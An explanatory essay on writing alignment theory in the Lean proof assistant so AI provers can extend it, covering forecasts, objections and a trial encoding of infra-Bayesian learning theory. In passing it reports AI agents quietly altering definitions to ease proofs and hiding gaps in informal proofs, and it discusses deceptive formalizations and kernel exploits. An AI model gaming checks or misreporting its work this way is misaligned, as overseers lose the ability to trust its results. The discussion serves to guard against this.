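# Writing alignment theory in machine-checkable form so that AI provers can extend it

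## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue. A small number of researchers work on the mathematical part of it. They try to define agents, beliefs and goals exactly and to prove theorems about them, hoping the theorems will one day apply to real AI systems. Much of this research is called agent foundations. They publish it in ordinary mathematical prose, in papers and forum posts, and other people check the results by reading them.

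The proposal is to move this material into a proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks proofs written in a formal language. Theorists would write the definitions, open questions and main results in that language now, leaving gaps where proofs are missing. AI provers, which are AI systems that find proofs a proof assistant can check, would fill the gaps and extend the theory as they improve. Nobody would have to read their failed attempts, because the proof assistant would reject them.

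The simplest version of the proposal is *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a forum post that an undergraduate wrote soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. It urges the field to agree on formal definitions and question statements, skip the proofs of known theorems, and have 100 to 1,000 questions per researcher ready when a strong prover appears. In a later comment, the student reported that the question bank did not exist because nobody had yet formalized most of the objects needed to state the questions, including probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria.

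In a crowdfunding application on Manifund, *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, a mathematician proposes to write a short article for each piece of theory, containing only definitions and statements, and then a formal file that follows the article but leaves the proofs open. AI systems would write most of the proofs in a second file. A different forum post, *squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal*, would have the prover do much more, producing designs for AI systems as well as theorems about them. People would read the designs but not run them.

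### How a proof assistant works

The proof assistant in most of this work is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 6, for instance, has the type `Nat`, the natural numbers. A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type, so Lean checks a proof by checking that the expression has that type. Dan Abramov explains to programmers that a theorem looks like any other definition, except that its declared type is the statement to prove.

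People write these expressions in a terse surface language, and Lean's elaborator translates them into a much smaller core language, filling in whatever the writer left implicit. The kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether to accept a proof, then checks the result, as the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes. People can also write proofs using tactics, short commands such as "argue by induction" that build the proof expression piece by piece. If a faulty tactic builds a wrong expression, the kernel will reject it, so users need not trust the tactics. Rocq, another proof assistant, also has a small trusted core and a large untrusted remainder.

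The following lines of Lean adapt an example from Learn X in Y Minutes, a collection of short programming tutorials.

```lean
-- definitions
def collatzStep (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

def repeatStep : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0,     n => n
  | k + 1, n => collatzStep (repeatStep k n)

-- a statement with its proof
theorem step_of_six : collatzStep 6 = 3 := by rfl

-- a statement with a placeholder
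theorem collatz :
    ∀ n : Nat, n > 0 → ∃ k : Nat, repeatStep k n = 1 := by sorry
```

The first definition halves an even number, and triples an odd number and adds one. The second applies this rule *k* times. In the first theorem, the statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after. The tactic `rfl` succeeds because both sides compute to the same number. The last theorem is the Collatz conjecture, that repeatedly applying the rule to any positive whole number eventually gives 1. It has no proof yet, only `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

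The placeholder `sorry` makes the proposal practical because it lets someone write a statement years before anyone can prove it, and lets others build on the statement in the meantime. But `sorry` relies on an axiom from which anything follows, and the Lean documentation warns against leaving it in finished proofs. A theorem that depends on an unproved one still shows the double check mark that the editor uses to signal success. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that to find the gap, a reader has to use the command `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms behind the theorem.

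The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, but it can't check whether the statement matches what the writer had in mind. Suppose someone types `3 * n - 1` in the first definition by mistake. Lean accepts the new definition, and `step_of_six` still goes through because 6 is even and the mistake affects only odd numbers. But under the altered rule, 5 leads to 14, 7, 20, 10 and back to 5, so it never reaches 1. An AI prover could now refute `collatz` with a valid proof that has no bearing on the Collatz conjecture. A theorem stating that the rule takes 7 to 22 would have exposed the error. Such a theorem is called a sanity-check lemma, a small and obviously desirable consequence that someone proves from a definition to test it. The Manifund applicant plans to put some in every file, though they catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

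The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), the notes for a release of 28 July, describes a fix for a bug that let malicious code make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem. Such bugs matter more for AI provers than for honest mathematicians, and the Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones. For these it recommends a tool named comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and comparator checks that the submitted proof proves that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. The bug fixed in July also got past comparator, but nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have it.

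Almost all formal mathematics builds on earlier formal work. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) reports that Mathlib, Lean's main community-maintained library, had passed 1.6 million lines by April 2026. According to lecture notes from MIT, anyone can apply a result in such a library without understanding its proof, because Lean enforces the conditions under which the result holds. Gaps in the library can matter just as much. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean that two standard algorithms for learning from reward converge. Mathlib already contained the theorem Zhang needed to define probabilities over infinitely long histories, but it had poor support for the usual method of proof, which uses differential equations, so Zhang took another route.

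Others are building libraries on topics closer to AI. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes one that includes the convergence of stochastic gradient descent (the basic method for training neural networks) and the theory of proper scoring rules, which reward honest probability estimates. Its pseudonymous developer is building it partly because AI systems may soon write research papers, and the developer wants to be able to ask them for formal versions of their theorems.

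### Four jobs that "formalizing" covers

Formalization means writing mathematics in the language of a proof assistant. The word is used for four different jobs, and most of the disagreement over what is worth doing now depends on which one people mean.

Choosing a definition means deciding which mathematical object should stand for an informal idea. This doesn't require a program, and in alignment theory it may well be the hardest part. The Manifund applicant concedes that the field lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system. The choice of definition can matter even in subjects that look settled, such as Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. In early papers, the size of each correction to an estimate depended on how often the learner had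 already tried that action in that situation. Modern versions don't use this count. Both versions are called Q-learning, but a proof about one doesn't automatically apply to the other. Zhang argues that convergence of the early version follows easily from a classical theorem, while the modern version needs a further step that is hard to formalize.

Encoding means writing the chosen definition in Lean. Mathematicians leave much to context. Ma (2026), in *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, lists six things a single integral sign might denote, including a Riemann integral, a Lebesgue integral and a relation between a function and its antiderivative. A human reader picks the right one without noticing, but whoever encodes the statement has to choose one explicitly. They also have to know the library's vocabulary. Zhang warns, for example, that Mathlib's `IsMarkovKernel`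 property has nothing to do with the Markov property of a Markov chain. An encoding is faithful if it means the same thing as its informal source.

Stating a theorem means writing the exact claim, with all its conditions, in terms of the encoded definitions. Without the condition `n > 0`, the conjecture in the example above is trivially false, because the rule takes 0 to 0 forever. More serious statements have many such conditions. An informal account might say that an algorithm converges if its corrections shrink at a suitable rate, but one of Zhang's formal theorems requires them to shrink as an inverse power of time, with an exponent strictly between two thirds and one. An open conjecture can be stated in the same way, with `sorry` in place of the missing proof.

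Proving is the last job, and the only one whose result the kernel checks. It is also the first job at which AI systems became useful. Zhang found that, as of November 2025, language models were mostly good at proving statements that somebody had already formalized. They could not yet reliably turn a theorem in ordinary language into a formal one, or design a framework that others could extend. Autoformalization is the use of an AI system to produce formal mathematics from ordinary mathematical text, and it may combine encoding, stating and proving.

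By September 2026, AI systems could write very long Lean proofs. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fully formalized its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem in Lean, and that Anthropic had done the same for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Users no longer need to write Lean code themselves, although one reader replied to the post that people who do not know Lean do not know what they have formalized.

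The proposal is usually that AI writes the proofs and people do the rest. The Manifund applicant has seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, so the applicant would write definitions and statements without AI assistance. The applicant adds that this is worthwhile when statements are short compared with their proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem is the ideal case, because its statement takes one line and its proof takes hundreds of pages. It is less clear that alignment theory fits this pattern, since a theorem about agents may need pages of definitions before anyone can state it.

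### The four bodies of theory

Learning theory studies when a program that learns from experience will end up predicting or acting well. The learner starts with a class of hypotheses that cannot include every possibility, and many classical theorems guarantee good predictions in the long run only if the truth is in that class. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory post, describes a learner that assumes it is seeing independent flips of a coin with some fixed bias, when the actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, but every flip in the next run lands on the other side. Its predictions never improve, however many flips it sees. Alignment researchers want theorems about how an AI system will behave over time in an environment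 it does not know. Proving such theorems is one of the broad aims of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a programme for a mathematical theory of agents and alignment.

Infra-Bayesianism grew out of Kosoy's agenda and is a theory of how an agent should learn and decide when none of its hypotheses is exactly true. An AI system in the physical world is always in that position, because the world contains the system and is more complex than any model the system can hold. Kosoy objects that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". An infra-Bayesian agent works with sets of probability distributions, which in the simplest case are closed and convex and are called credal sets. It judges each action by its worst expected result over the set. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of a bet. Omega, an excellent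 predictor, asks Bob one of two yes-no questions; a right answer wins Bob $1.10 and a wrong one costs him $1. Bob thinks he has an even chance of getting either question right, so he bets. But he has the right answer to both only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time Omega can choose a question he will get wrong, so he loses about 48 cents a round on average. Ingrid, who is infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega might choose, finds that any bet loses money on average in the worst case, and declines.

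A commenter on the post doubted that the complexity of single hypotheses makes learning hard, and described a learner that can tell two functions apart with one well-chosen query even though it can compute neither efficiently. The reply accepted the point but called such cases contrived. It considered it very implausible that any hypothesis class that people can write down and a program can learn contains an exact description of the universe.

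Logical induction deals with a different kind of uncertainty. Someone who has a program's complete source code may still not know what it will output, because running it would take too long. Ordinary probability theory is little help here because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on agent foundations, proposed treating probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays a dollar if the claim turns out to be provable, and the reasoner sets the prices day by day. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. This matters for alignment because an AI system reasoning about its own code, or about a successor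 it might build, can have the whole program and still be unable to work out what it will do.

Decision theory studies what an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. The standard answers differ when something can predict the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers an open box with a thousand dollars and a closed box. The closed box holds a million dollars only if the predictor expected the chooser to leave the open box behind. Taking both boxes brings a thousand dollars more whatever the closed box already contains, yet people who take only the closed box tend to leave much richer. AI systems could face such situations quite often, because others may be able to inspect or copy their code. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* mentions, as a possible goal of alignment research, the search for an ideal decision theory that an AI could implement.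 It connects this goal to the trouble with hypotheses described above: if the predictor, Omega, can model the agent, Bob, perfectly, then Bob cannot model Omega equally well, because his model would have to contain a complete model of himself. A later post in the same series treats Newcomb-like problems with infra-Bayesian tools.

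## The arguments for starting now and for waiting

Most of the arguments on both sides date from before AI systems could write long formal proofs. Several rest on forecasts, some of which can now be checked against what happened.

### The case for hurrying

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, by a student who posts as lunatic_at_large, argues that alignment theory may pay off even if powerful AI is close, contrary to a common impression among alignment researchers that there would be no time for it. AI abilities improve at different speeds, and the post argues that formally checked mathematics should improve unusually fast because of how developers train models by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the good attempts. Judging attempts is slow or unreliable in most subjects, but Lean's kernel can check proofs immediately,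 for as many attempts as the developer can run. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes Lean proofs, had already reached silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The student expected near-superhuman provers within months.

Once a theorist can put questions at any hour to an AI system as capable as an outstanding doctoral student, the bottleneck becomes posing problems rather than solving them. This argument depends on an expected period in which AI systems prove theorems brilliantly but still plan long projects badly. An AI system that could run a research project by itself could presumably also choose its own questions, which would make a stock of human questions much less useful.

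The student also distrusted informal proofs from AI. Most models of the time hid or played down the gaps in proofs they could not finish, and the student expected the gaps to get harder to spot as models improved. Some mathematicians with no stake in alignment reached a similar position. In Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete*, Emily Riehl described an argument for rejecting any AI proof that is beyond human understanding and written only in ordinary language, and asking for a formal one instead. She defended such a rule in *Discussion* (2025), a thread on Lean Zulip, the chat forum for Lean users. She pointed out that a human proof has more evidence behind it than the paper shows, because somebody can often supply a missing step and the theorem is often true even if a step is wrong.

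Timothy Chow replied that such a rule would reward lying, because authors could avoid months of work with a proof assistant by not disclosing that they had used a language model. That is a problem for journals, but much less of one for theorists who want to know whether their own results hold. Terence Tao suggested a less laborious arrangement, in which authors formalize only a paper's most intricate argument and take the preparatory lemmas as axioms, supported by ordinary references.

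Proof assistants come close to preventing a model from passing off an invalid proof, apart from bugs in the kernel, but they do nothing to stop it from altering a definition and proving a slightly different theorem. The student's claim that they "completely neutralize" a model's ability to deceive people mathematically is therefore too strong.

Because of these premises, the student advised people to settle definitions and stock up on questions. But the stated benefit of the question banks is small, since without them people would lose only "a week or two" thinking of what to ask. That loss is serious if the window lasts a few months but trivial if it lasts years. One early commenter agreed with the general direction but thought the window could easily last several years.

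### How the forecast turned out

The student gave the field two to three months to prepare, which would have put strong provers at about March 2025. In November 2025, Chow recalled on Lean Zulip that two mathematicians, Alexeev and Mixon, had a "multi-day struggle" to get a Lean proof of a fact so simple that a combinatorics paper would not bother to prove it. He concluded that newcomers to Lean would not be formalizing whole papers soon. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an engineer at the software verification company Galois, describes an intermediate stage in which Claude Code completed many complex proof steps independently but still needed an expert to act as its "project manager". By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had the enormous formalizations of Navier–Stokes and Fermat's Last Theorem.

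Chow's pessimism lasted less than a year. The student was right about the direction but roughly eight to eighteen months early, depending on when in that interval one dates the arrival of strong provers.

This record suggests that strong proving arrived together with longer-range planning, not before it as the student had expected, which makes the window harder to find. Claude Code is a general programming agent, and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a very large engineering project that needs sustained organization. None of these projects tested whether AI systems can now pose good questions in agent foundations, which is a separate ability.

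The preparations stalled for a more ordinary reason. Writing the definitions turned out to be most of the work, and nobody could write the questions until it was done. The student had planned to write the definitions in advance so that nobody would waste time on them later. After a few weeks of learning Lean, the student opened a repository and a planning document for the missing objects, but the project became too big for one undergraduate's winter break. Once one formalization is finished, however, later ones can reuse its basic setting, as Irving noted in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023).

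Missing definitions also largely keep a subject off the official Lean leaderboard for AI provers, which is meant for hard problems that people can state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of additional setup. If developers improve their systems on problems where they can measure progress, agent foundations will benefit only from whatever skill carries over from other mathematics. This is a reason to encode at least the basic objects early, but it assumes that skill carries over poorly, which the recent long formalizations make less likely.

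### Proofs as one step in a loop

Vanessa Kosoy had made a related argument a few months before the student, in a forum comment on AlphaProof's success. She thought that good enough AI proof assistants could speed up agent foundations so much that they might determine whether the field succeeds. She added that much safety research gets harder as AI systems grow more capable, but more capable systems make this research faster, and in a relatively safe way, so the benefit is largest in the most dangerous period.

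She thought agent foundations involves more than solving formally stated problems, because much of the research is a search for the right formalization. Proofs are an essential part of that search. A theorist proposes a definition, works out its consequences, finds that a hoped-for theorem fails or that something absurd is provable, then changes the definition and starts again. A prover speeds up working out the consequences. Someone replied to her comment that this helps only until proof search is plentiful and all the bottlenecks are elsewhere. For example, if a theorist spends half her time on proofs, even an instant prover can at most double her pace.

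Kosoy and the student give different reasons for encoding definitions. The student wanted a consensus on definitions first, so that many questions could be built on them. In Kosoy's loop, even a bad definition is worth encoding if a prover can quickly show that it is bad, because the theorist loses only the time spent encoding it. Encoding quickly therefore matters more than encoding early.

Her comment also started an argument about whether research on provers would bring dangerous AI closer. Kosoy considered the direct risk small, because discovering theorems was not what drove progress in AI. If that ever changed, she wrote, it would mean that people finally understood something about what they were building, which would be very good news. Another commenter worried that the techniques that make a prover work could also improve the reasoning of general language models, leaving less time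 for safety research. The commenter noted that DeepMind's announcement of AlphaProof had also described a second system, built on its general model Gemini, that reasoned about the same Olympiad problems in ordinary language.

Kosoy answered that mathematics differs from most other subjects because a computer can produce and check endless examples. She also limited her claim to a hypothetical safety-conscious project that kept its techniques secret and perhaps gave access only to selected people. She said she was not endorsing prover research at DeepMind and did not regard its parent company, Alphabet, as a responsible actor. The commenter doubted that the kind of project she described could exist, because prover research might need so much computing power that only a large company could do it, and the ideas would then spread to other teams there. The commenter also thought that language models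 might eventually grade reasoning steps outside mathematics, less precisely but well enough to train on.

Later evidence supports the commenter's view on transfer. Models that do well in mathematics tend to do well in programming and other reasoning tasks too, and reinforcement learning on mathematics alone can improve reasoning in other domains. Mathematics companies also face commercial pressure to move into programming. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2026) jokes that 2026 is the year investors push them all into program synthesis, meaning software that writes software.

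But the objection applies to building provers. Someone who defines a credal set in Lean is using provers that large companies have already built for their own reasons, and the definition adds at most a little training material. Shortening timelines was a serious worry for Kosoy's hypothetical laboratory in 2024, but it is a weak objection to encoding alignment theory in 2026.

### The 2026 version

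The student feared that theorists would have nothing ready to ask a strong prover. The Manifund applicant is writing when AI systems are already good at Lean, and so worries instead that theorists will trust a strong prover with the wrong task. The plan therefore leaves definitions and statements to humans.

The candidates for encoding include work by Kosoy, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, and by LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer kinds of AI. They also include older results from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, such as logical induction and quantilizers (agents that pick at random from the better actions available instead of always taking the highest-scoring one). The applicant would ask researchers which of these they want. Each piece would come with settings for comparator and a note of any differences from the source.

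The plan's division of labour is blurred because the applicant would sometimes leave a definition as a placeholder, if other theorems in the file constrain it enough. For example, a file could define the whole-number square root by leaving the function *r* blank and requiring a proof that, for every natural number *n*, *r*(*n*)² ≤ *n* < (*r*(*n*) + 1)². Only one function satisfies this, so a prover can safely choose the definition. If the writer forgets the second inequality, the function that always returns 0 also qualifies, and a prover may well choose it because the proof is easy. For a definition of belief or agency, nobody may know whether the listed properties also allow a definition that is just as useless.

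The applicant concedes that the field lacks good definitions more than proofs, which weakens the claim that a Lean collection will soon produce new theory. The applicant expects much of the value to come instead from practice. AI systems are only slightly adversarial at present when they formalize definitions, so people can practise writing and checking statements while mistakes do little harm. Later they could take an AI system's claimed discovery, ask for an informal description, formalize the claim by hand and demand a proof. The applicant also suggests paying bounties for proofs and testing how well people detect deliberately deceptive formalizations. The application asked for at most $30,000 and had no bids in late July 2026.

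Miranda gives the best general defence of this division of labour. A reader of a machine-checked result has to understand only the statement, definitions and assumptions, which together are usually much shorter than the proof. Checking a translation takes far less work than checking an argument, though Miranda adds that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

Joseph Myers, writing on Lean Zulip, raises a problem that this defence does not address. People who build a formal library learn, largely from the inconvenience of proving things, why one way of setting up a concept works better than another. An AI system might produce a thousand tidy proofs from awkward definitions without reporting that the same difficulty keeps recurring. Under the Manifund plan, the person who writes the definitions would rarely encounter that difficulty. This may not matter much in a mature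 subject, but in a field short of good definitions it could remove one of the main ways of noticing a bad one. The obvious remedy is to have the prover report recurring obstacles, or to have the theorist do a few proofs by hand.

### Objections from a proof engineer

Quinn Dougherty has worked with proof assistants for years and says he has tried and failed four or five times to solve alignment. His best-known warning is about a different plan, which is to specify what a safe AI system should do and then prove that a real system does it. Such a proof would show that the system meets its specification, but he considers it more dangerous that the specification may not match the world. Most of this warning does not apply to encoding a theory of agents, because the encoding isn't meant to guarantee anything about a real system.

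Two of his objections do apply. The first is that formal methods take assumptions as given. Formalization begins after somebody has stated them as premises, and in a young field most of the important work happens before that. Dougherty said that computer-checked textbooks are fun but that working through one is unlikely to teach the hard or important parts of alignment research.

A commenter replied that formalization could be applied to the assumptions themselves. Researchers would list every assumption that each alignment approach needs, such as "pure self-supervised learning does not produce strategic behaviour", in a table with approaches as rows and assumptions as columns. They would then rank the approaches by how well grounded their assumptions are, and make progress by improving a proof so that it needs a weaker or better supported assumption. The commenter agreed that certifying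 a real system this way would be largely intractable.

The reply works well for assumptions left unstated in a prose argument, because Lean rejects any proof that uses an undeclared premise. It helps less with assumptions that are stated openly but that nobody doubts. For example, a formal theorem in classical learning theory would explicitly state the premise that the truth lies in the learner's hypothesis class. Infra-Bayesianism exists because people asked whether an AI system in the physical world could ever satisfy that premise, and using a proof assistant would not have led them to that question.

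Dougherty's second objection is that a proof nobody understands is only evidence. He imagines that aliens send a one-gigabyte file containing a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof assistant accepts it. He would still want people to be free to disbelieve the result. A commenter asked what could have gone wrong, since a hardware error is astronomically unlikely and anyone can check whether the file states the Riemann hypothesis. Dougherty answered that a bug or a mistake in the formalization was more likely, but that his main concern was understanding. He said mathematicians advance by understanding proofs, and he suspected that agent foundations researchers care more about understanding than about certainty. A friend had suggested splitting a million lines among a thousand experts. He guessed that this would give two or three times as much assurance as trusting the computer,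 but would still leave nobody who understood the whole.

Miranda's division of labour addresses certainty, because a person can study the statement and leave the gigabyte-long proof to the kernel, but it doesn't supply understanding. Tao argued similarly on Lean Zulip that a machine's proof can be entirely correct and still lack the insight that people gain from failed attempts and comparisons with earlier work, some of which shows in how they write the proof. Eric Vergo replied that AI systems working in Lean leave a complete record of their attempts, errors and changes of strategy, whereas people forget theirs and wipe their blackboards. Tao agreed, saying that when he used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better mathematical constructions, the record of attempts was sometimes more interesting than the result. Someone still has to read those records, and in agent foundations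 the readers would probably be the same few theorists whose time is already scarce.

The objection matters less if a theorist only wants to know whether a conjecture is true so that she can drop a bad definition, because an opaque proof is enough for that. The proof may be of little use, though, if she wants to understand why the conjecture is true so that she can find a better definition.

Dougherty's later position is more favourable to provers than his early warnings. In his 2025 essay *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, he still rejects specifying human values or proving an AI system correct, but he makes "a specific bet" that very superhuman proof-writing will arrive before catastrophe. He would apply that ability to software, both to make critical infrastructure harder to attack and to confine an AI system so that it can affect the world only through code that it has proved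 to meet a specification. The specifications for these uses can be short and fairly clear. Dougherty therefore shares the student's first premise but disagrees about where the proofs would do the most good.

### Unfinished theory as instructions for later AI

Another argument for working now doesn't depend on any particular forecast about provers. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that AI systems will probably carry alignment research forward eventually, but people will have to direct them, and can only do so toward lines of research that somebody has already made reasonably clear. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can serve as a prompt. Without one, people would rely more on the AI system's own judgement of what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, which have no quick applications to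 justify them otherwise.

Nikola Jurkovic accepted the general idea but argued that if AI systems are going to do the labour, researchers should delay engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes much less work. This counts against doing some of the formalization work now, because encoding a settled definition in Lean is close to engineering. If the hours it takes halve every year, waiting two years saves three quarters of them. Jurkovic also advised researchers to build credibility now, because AI systems will work on an agenda only if the people in charge of them, or the systems themselves, choose it. Agreement among people spreads slowly, and better AI doesn't make it easier to reach. So of the student's two requests, the consensus on definitions deserves early effort more than the Lean files do.

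John Wentworth disagreed that laboratory leaders would choose which research agendas the models work on, because several companies sell access to nearly the best models and outside researchers can use them on any agenda. Lucas Teixeira replied that companies would keep more of their computing power for their own use once AI could automate research. Thane Ruthenis replied that companies might restrict their best models once these became useful for cyberwarfare. A library of formal conjectures would be much less useful to outside researchers if they could not run a strong prover on it.

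Nesov's argument supports writing the theory down clearly, but it gives no particular reason to write it in Lean, since an AI system able to take over a research agenda could presumably read a good paper and translate it. Lean has two possible advantages. First, a theorist who encodes a definition has to settle questions she could skip in prose, and she will be harder to consult later. Second, a checked proof is valid even if an untrustworthy system wrote it, provided that people fixed the statement beforehand, whereas such a system's essay on decision theory might be worth nothing. This matters because some of Nesov's critics objected that the AI systems he hopes to recruit will themselves be misaligned.

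Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, estimated that short timelines make long-range research perhaps ten times less useful. He gave no calculation, but his reasons are clear. Work on theory takes time away from current models and policy. Researchers who already work on theory have a motive to believe Nesov. And if agent foundations is on the wrong track, handing it to future AI systems could entrench its mistakes, especially if people have built a large formal library on the first definitions.

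The argument also depends less on short timelines than its title suggests. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note, recommends weighing each scenario by its probability and by how much a given strategy would achieve in it. If powerful AI is decades away, theorists can do much of the work themselves and lose little by waiting a year or two for cheaper encoding. If it is very close, nobody will have time to use the library. Early encoding is most useful between these extremes, when capable provers are available for a few years and people still choose what the provers work on.

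### Which premises can be tested

Whether a definition captures what people mean by agency or safety is partly a philosophical question that no experiment will settle completely, but most of the other premises are empirical.

| Premise | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Provers improve before AI systems can run whole research projects. | Give the same models hard Lean problems and long research tasks at regular intervals, and compare the dates at which they match experts on each. |
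| Posing questions, not answering them, limits progress. | Give a strong prover a hundred formally stated open problems in agent foundations. Count how many it settles, and how many of the answers change what researchers do next. |
| Opaque proofs are still useful to theorists. | Give some theorists only the verdict on a conjecture and others a readable proof, then compare how they revise their definitions. |
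| AI systems cannot yet be trusted to write definitions. | Have AI systems and human experts encode the same papers separately, and ask reviewers who do not know which is which to look for errors. |
| People can spot a wrong formal statement. | Plant errors in Lean files and measure how many readers find, with and without AI assistance. |
| A formal version helps later AI systems more than clear prose does. | Give one group of AI agents the papers alone and another the papers with Lean files, and compare their results on the same open problems. |
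| Work on provers makes general AI more capable. | Train two otherwise identical models, one with formal proofs and one without, and compare them on tasks outside mathematics. |
| Encoding gets cheaper faster than the chance to use it runs out. | Record the hours and computing costs of similar encodings each year, along with researchers' access to the best provers. |

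## A trial encoding of infra-Bayesian learning theory

Infra-Bayesian learning theory shows roughly how much someone would have to write to build a question bank like the student's. Its main question is whether an agent can learn to act well from incomplete hypotheses, and stating that question takes about seven definitions. The easiest version to encode uses only credal sets, as Brittany Gelb's introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* does, and a fixed number of rounds, as *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) does.

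### The definitions in order

In each round, an agent chooses an action from a finite set *A* and receives an observation from a finite set *O*. A history is the list of actions and observations so far. A policy π is a rule that takes any history and returns the next action:

π : histories → *A*

An environment μ specifies the probability of each observation, given the history and the agent's latest action. Running a policy in an environment for *n* rounds produces a probability distribution over complete histories. Each complete history has a reward *r*, defined here as the average reward per round.

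A credal set *K* is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions over complete histories. "Convex" means that *K* contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it contains any distribution its members come arbitrarily close to. For a single coin toss, the distributions that give heads a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, inclusive, form a credal set. The distributions that give heads a probability of at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 don't, because an even mixture of 0.25 and 0.75 gives 0.5, which is excluded.

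The lower expectation of a quantity *f* is its smallest expected value over the set:

*L*(*K*, *f*) = min over *P* in *K* of *P*(*f*)

Here *P*(*f*) is the expected value of *f* under the distribution *P*. If *f* is the reward, the lower expectation is the average reward the agent is guaranteed, whichever member of *K* is correct.

Which histories occur depends on what the agent does, so each policy has its own credal set. A hypothesis is therefore a set *E* of environments. For each policy π it yields a credal set *E*(π), which consists of the distributions that π produces in those environments, together with their mixtures and limits. The value of a policy under a hypothesis is its guaranteed reward:

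*V*(*E*, π) = *L*(*E*(π), *r*)

A maximin policy is one with the best guarantee:

*V*(*E*, π) ≥ *V*(*E*, π′) for every policy π′

A hypothesis class *H* = {*E*₁, *E*₂, …} is a collection of these partial descriptions. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a program that sets a city's traffic lights. Residents make a fixed but unknown average number of leisure trips, which they divide unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. Each hypothesis specifies the average number of trips but not how they are divided. The program can learn the average, but it can only plan for the worst possible division.

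Regret measures what the agent loses by not knowing which hypothesis is correct:

Reg(*E*, π) = [max over π′ of *V*(*E*, π′)] − *V*(*E*, π)

The comparison is with someone who knows that *E* is correct but still doesn't know which environment in *E* is the real one. A class is learnable if there are policies π₁, π₂, …, one for each number of rounds, that do well without knowing the hypothesis in advance:

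Reg(*E*, πₙ) → 0 as *n* → ∞, for every *E* in *H*

Kosoy and Pathak prove a result of this kind for a class in which each hypothesis consists of linear constraints on the average outcome. Their learner runs in polynomial time, and its total regret grows roughly as √*n*, so its regret per round shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*. They also show that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard.

Even the definition of an efficient learner needs care. Kosoy and Pathak require total regret to grow no faster than *n* raised to some fixed exponent below 1. If a formalizer required only that regret grow more slowly than *n*, a learner that needs exponential time could count as efficient by delaying its long computation until so many rounds had passed that the computing time was polynomial in the amount of data.

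### A coin and two kinds of regret

Suppose a coin lands heads with some probability *p* between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent can either take a bet that pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails, or receive 0.45 for certain. The bet's expected value is *p*, so its lower expectation is 0.4, and the maximin choice is the certain payment. A Bayesian agent that considered every *p* in the range equally likely would value the bet at 0.5 and take the bet.

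Kosoy uses the same kind of calculation to explain the Ellsberg paradox. People usually prefer betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to betting on an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. If the credal set for the unknown urn contains probabilities of red from 0.4 to 0.6, a $100 bet on either colour is worth $40. No single probability can give both values, because the two would then add up to $100.

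The regret defined above compares guarantees. Call it infra-Bayesian regret. A reader trained in ordinary learning theory might instead compare the agent with the best policy for the actual environment, and then take the worst case. If *w*(μ, π) is the expected reward of π in environment μ, this worst-case classical regret is:

CReg(*E*, π) = max over μ in *E* of [max over π′ of *w*(μ, π′) − *w*(μ, π)]

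The two formulas combine the same ingredients in a different order, and for the coin they rank the choices in opposite ways.

| Choice | Reward if *p* = 0.4 | Reward if *p* = 0.6 | Lower expectation | Infra-Bayesian regret | Worst-case classical regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Certain payment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.15 |

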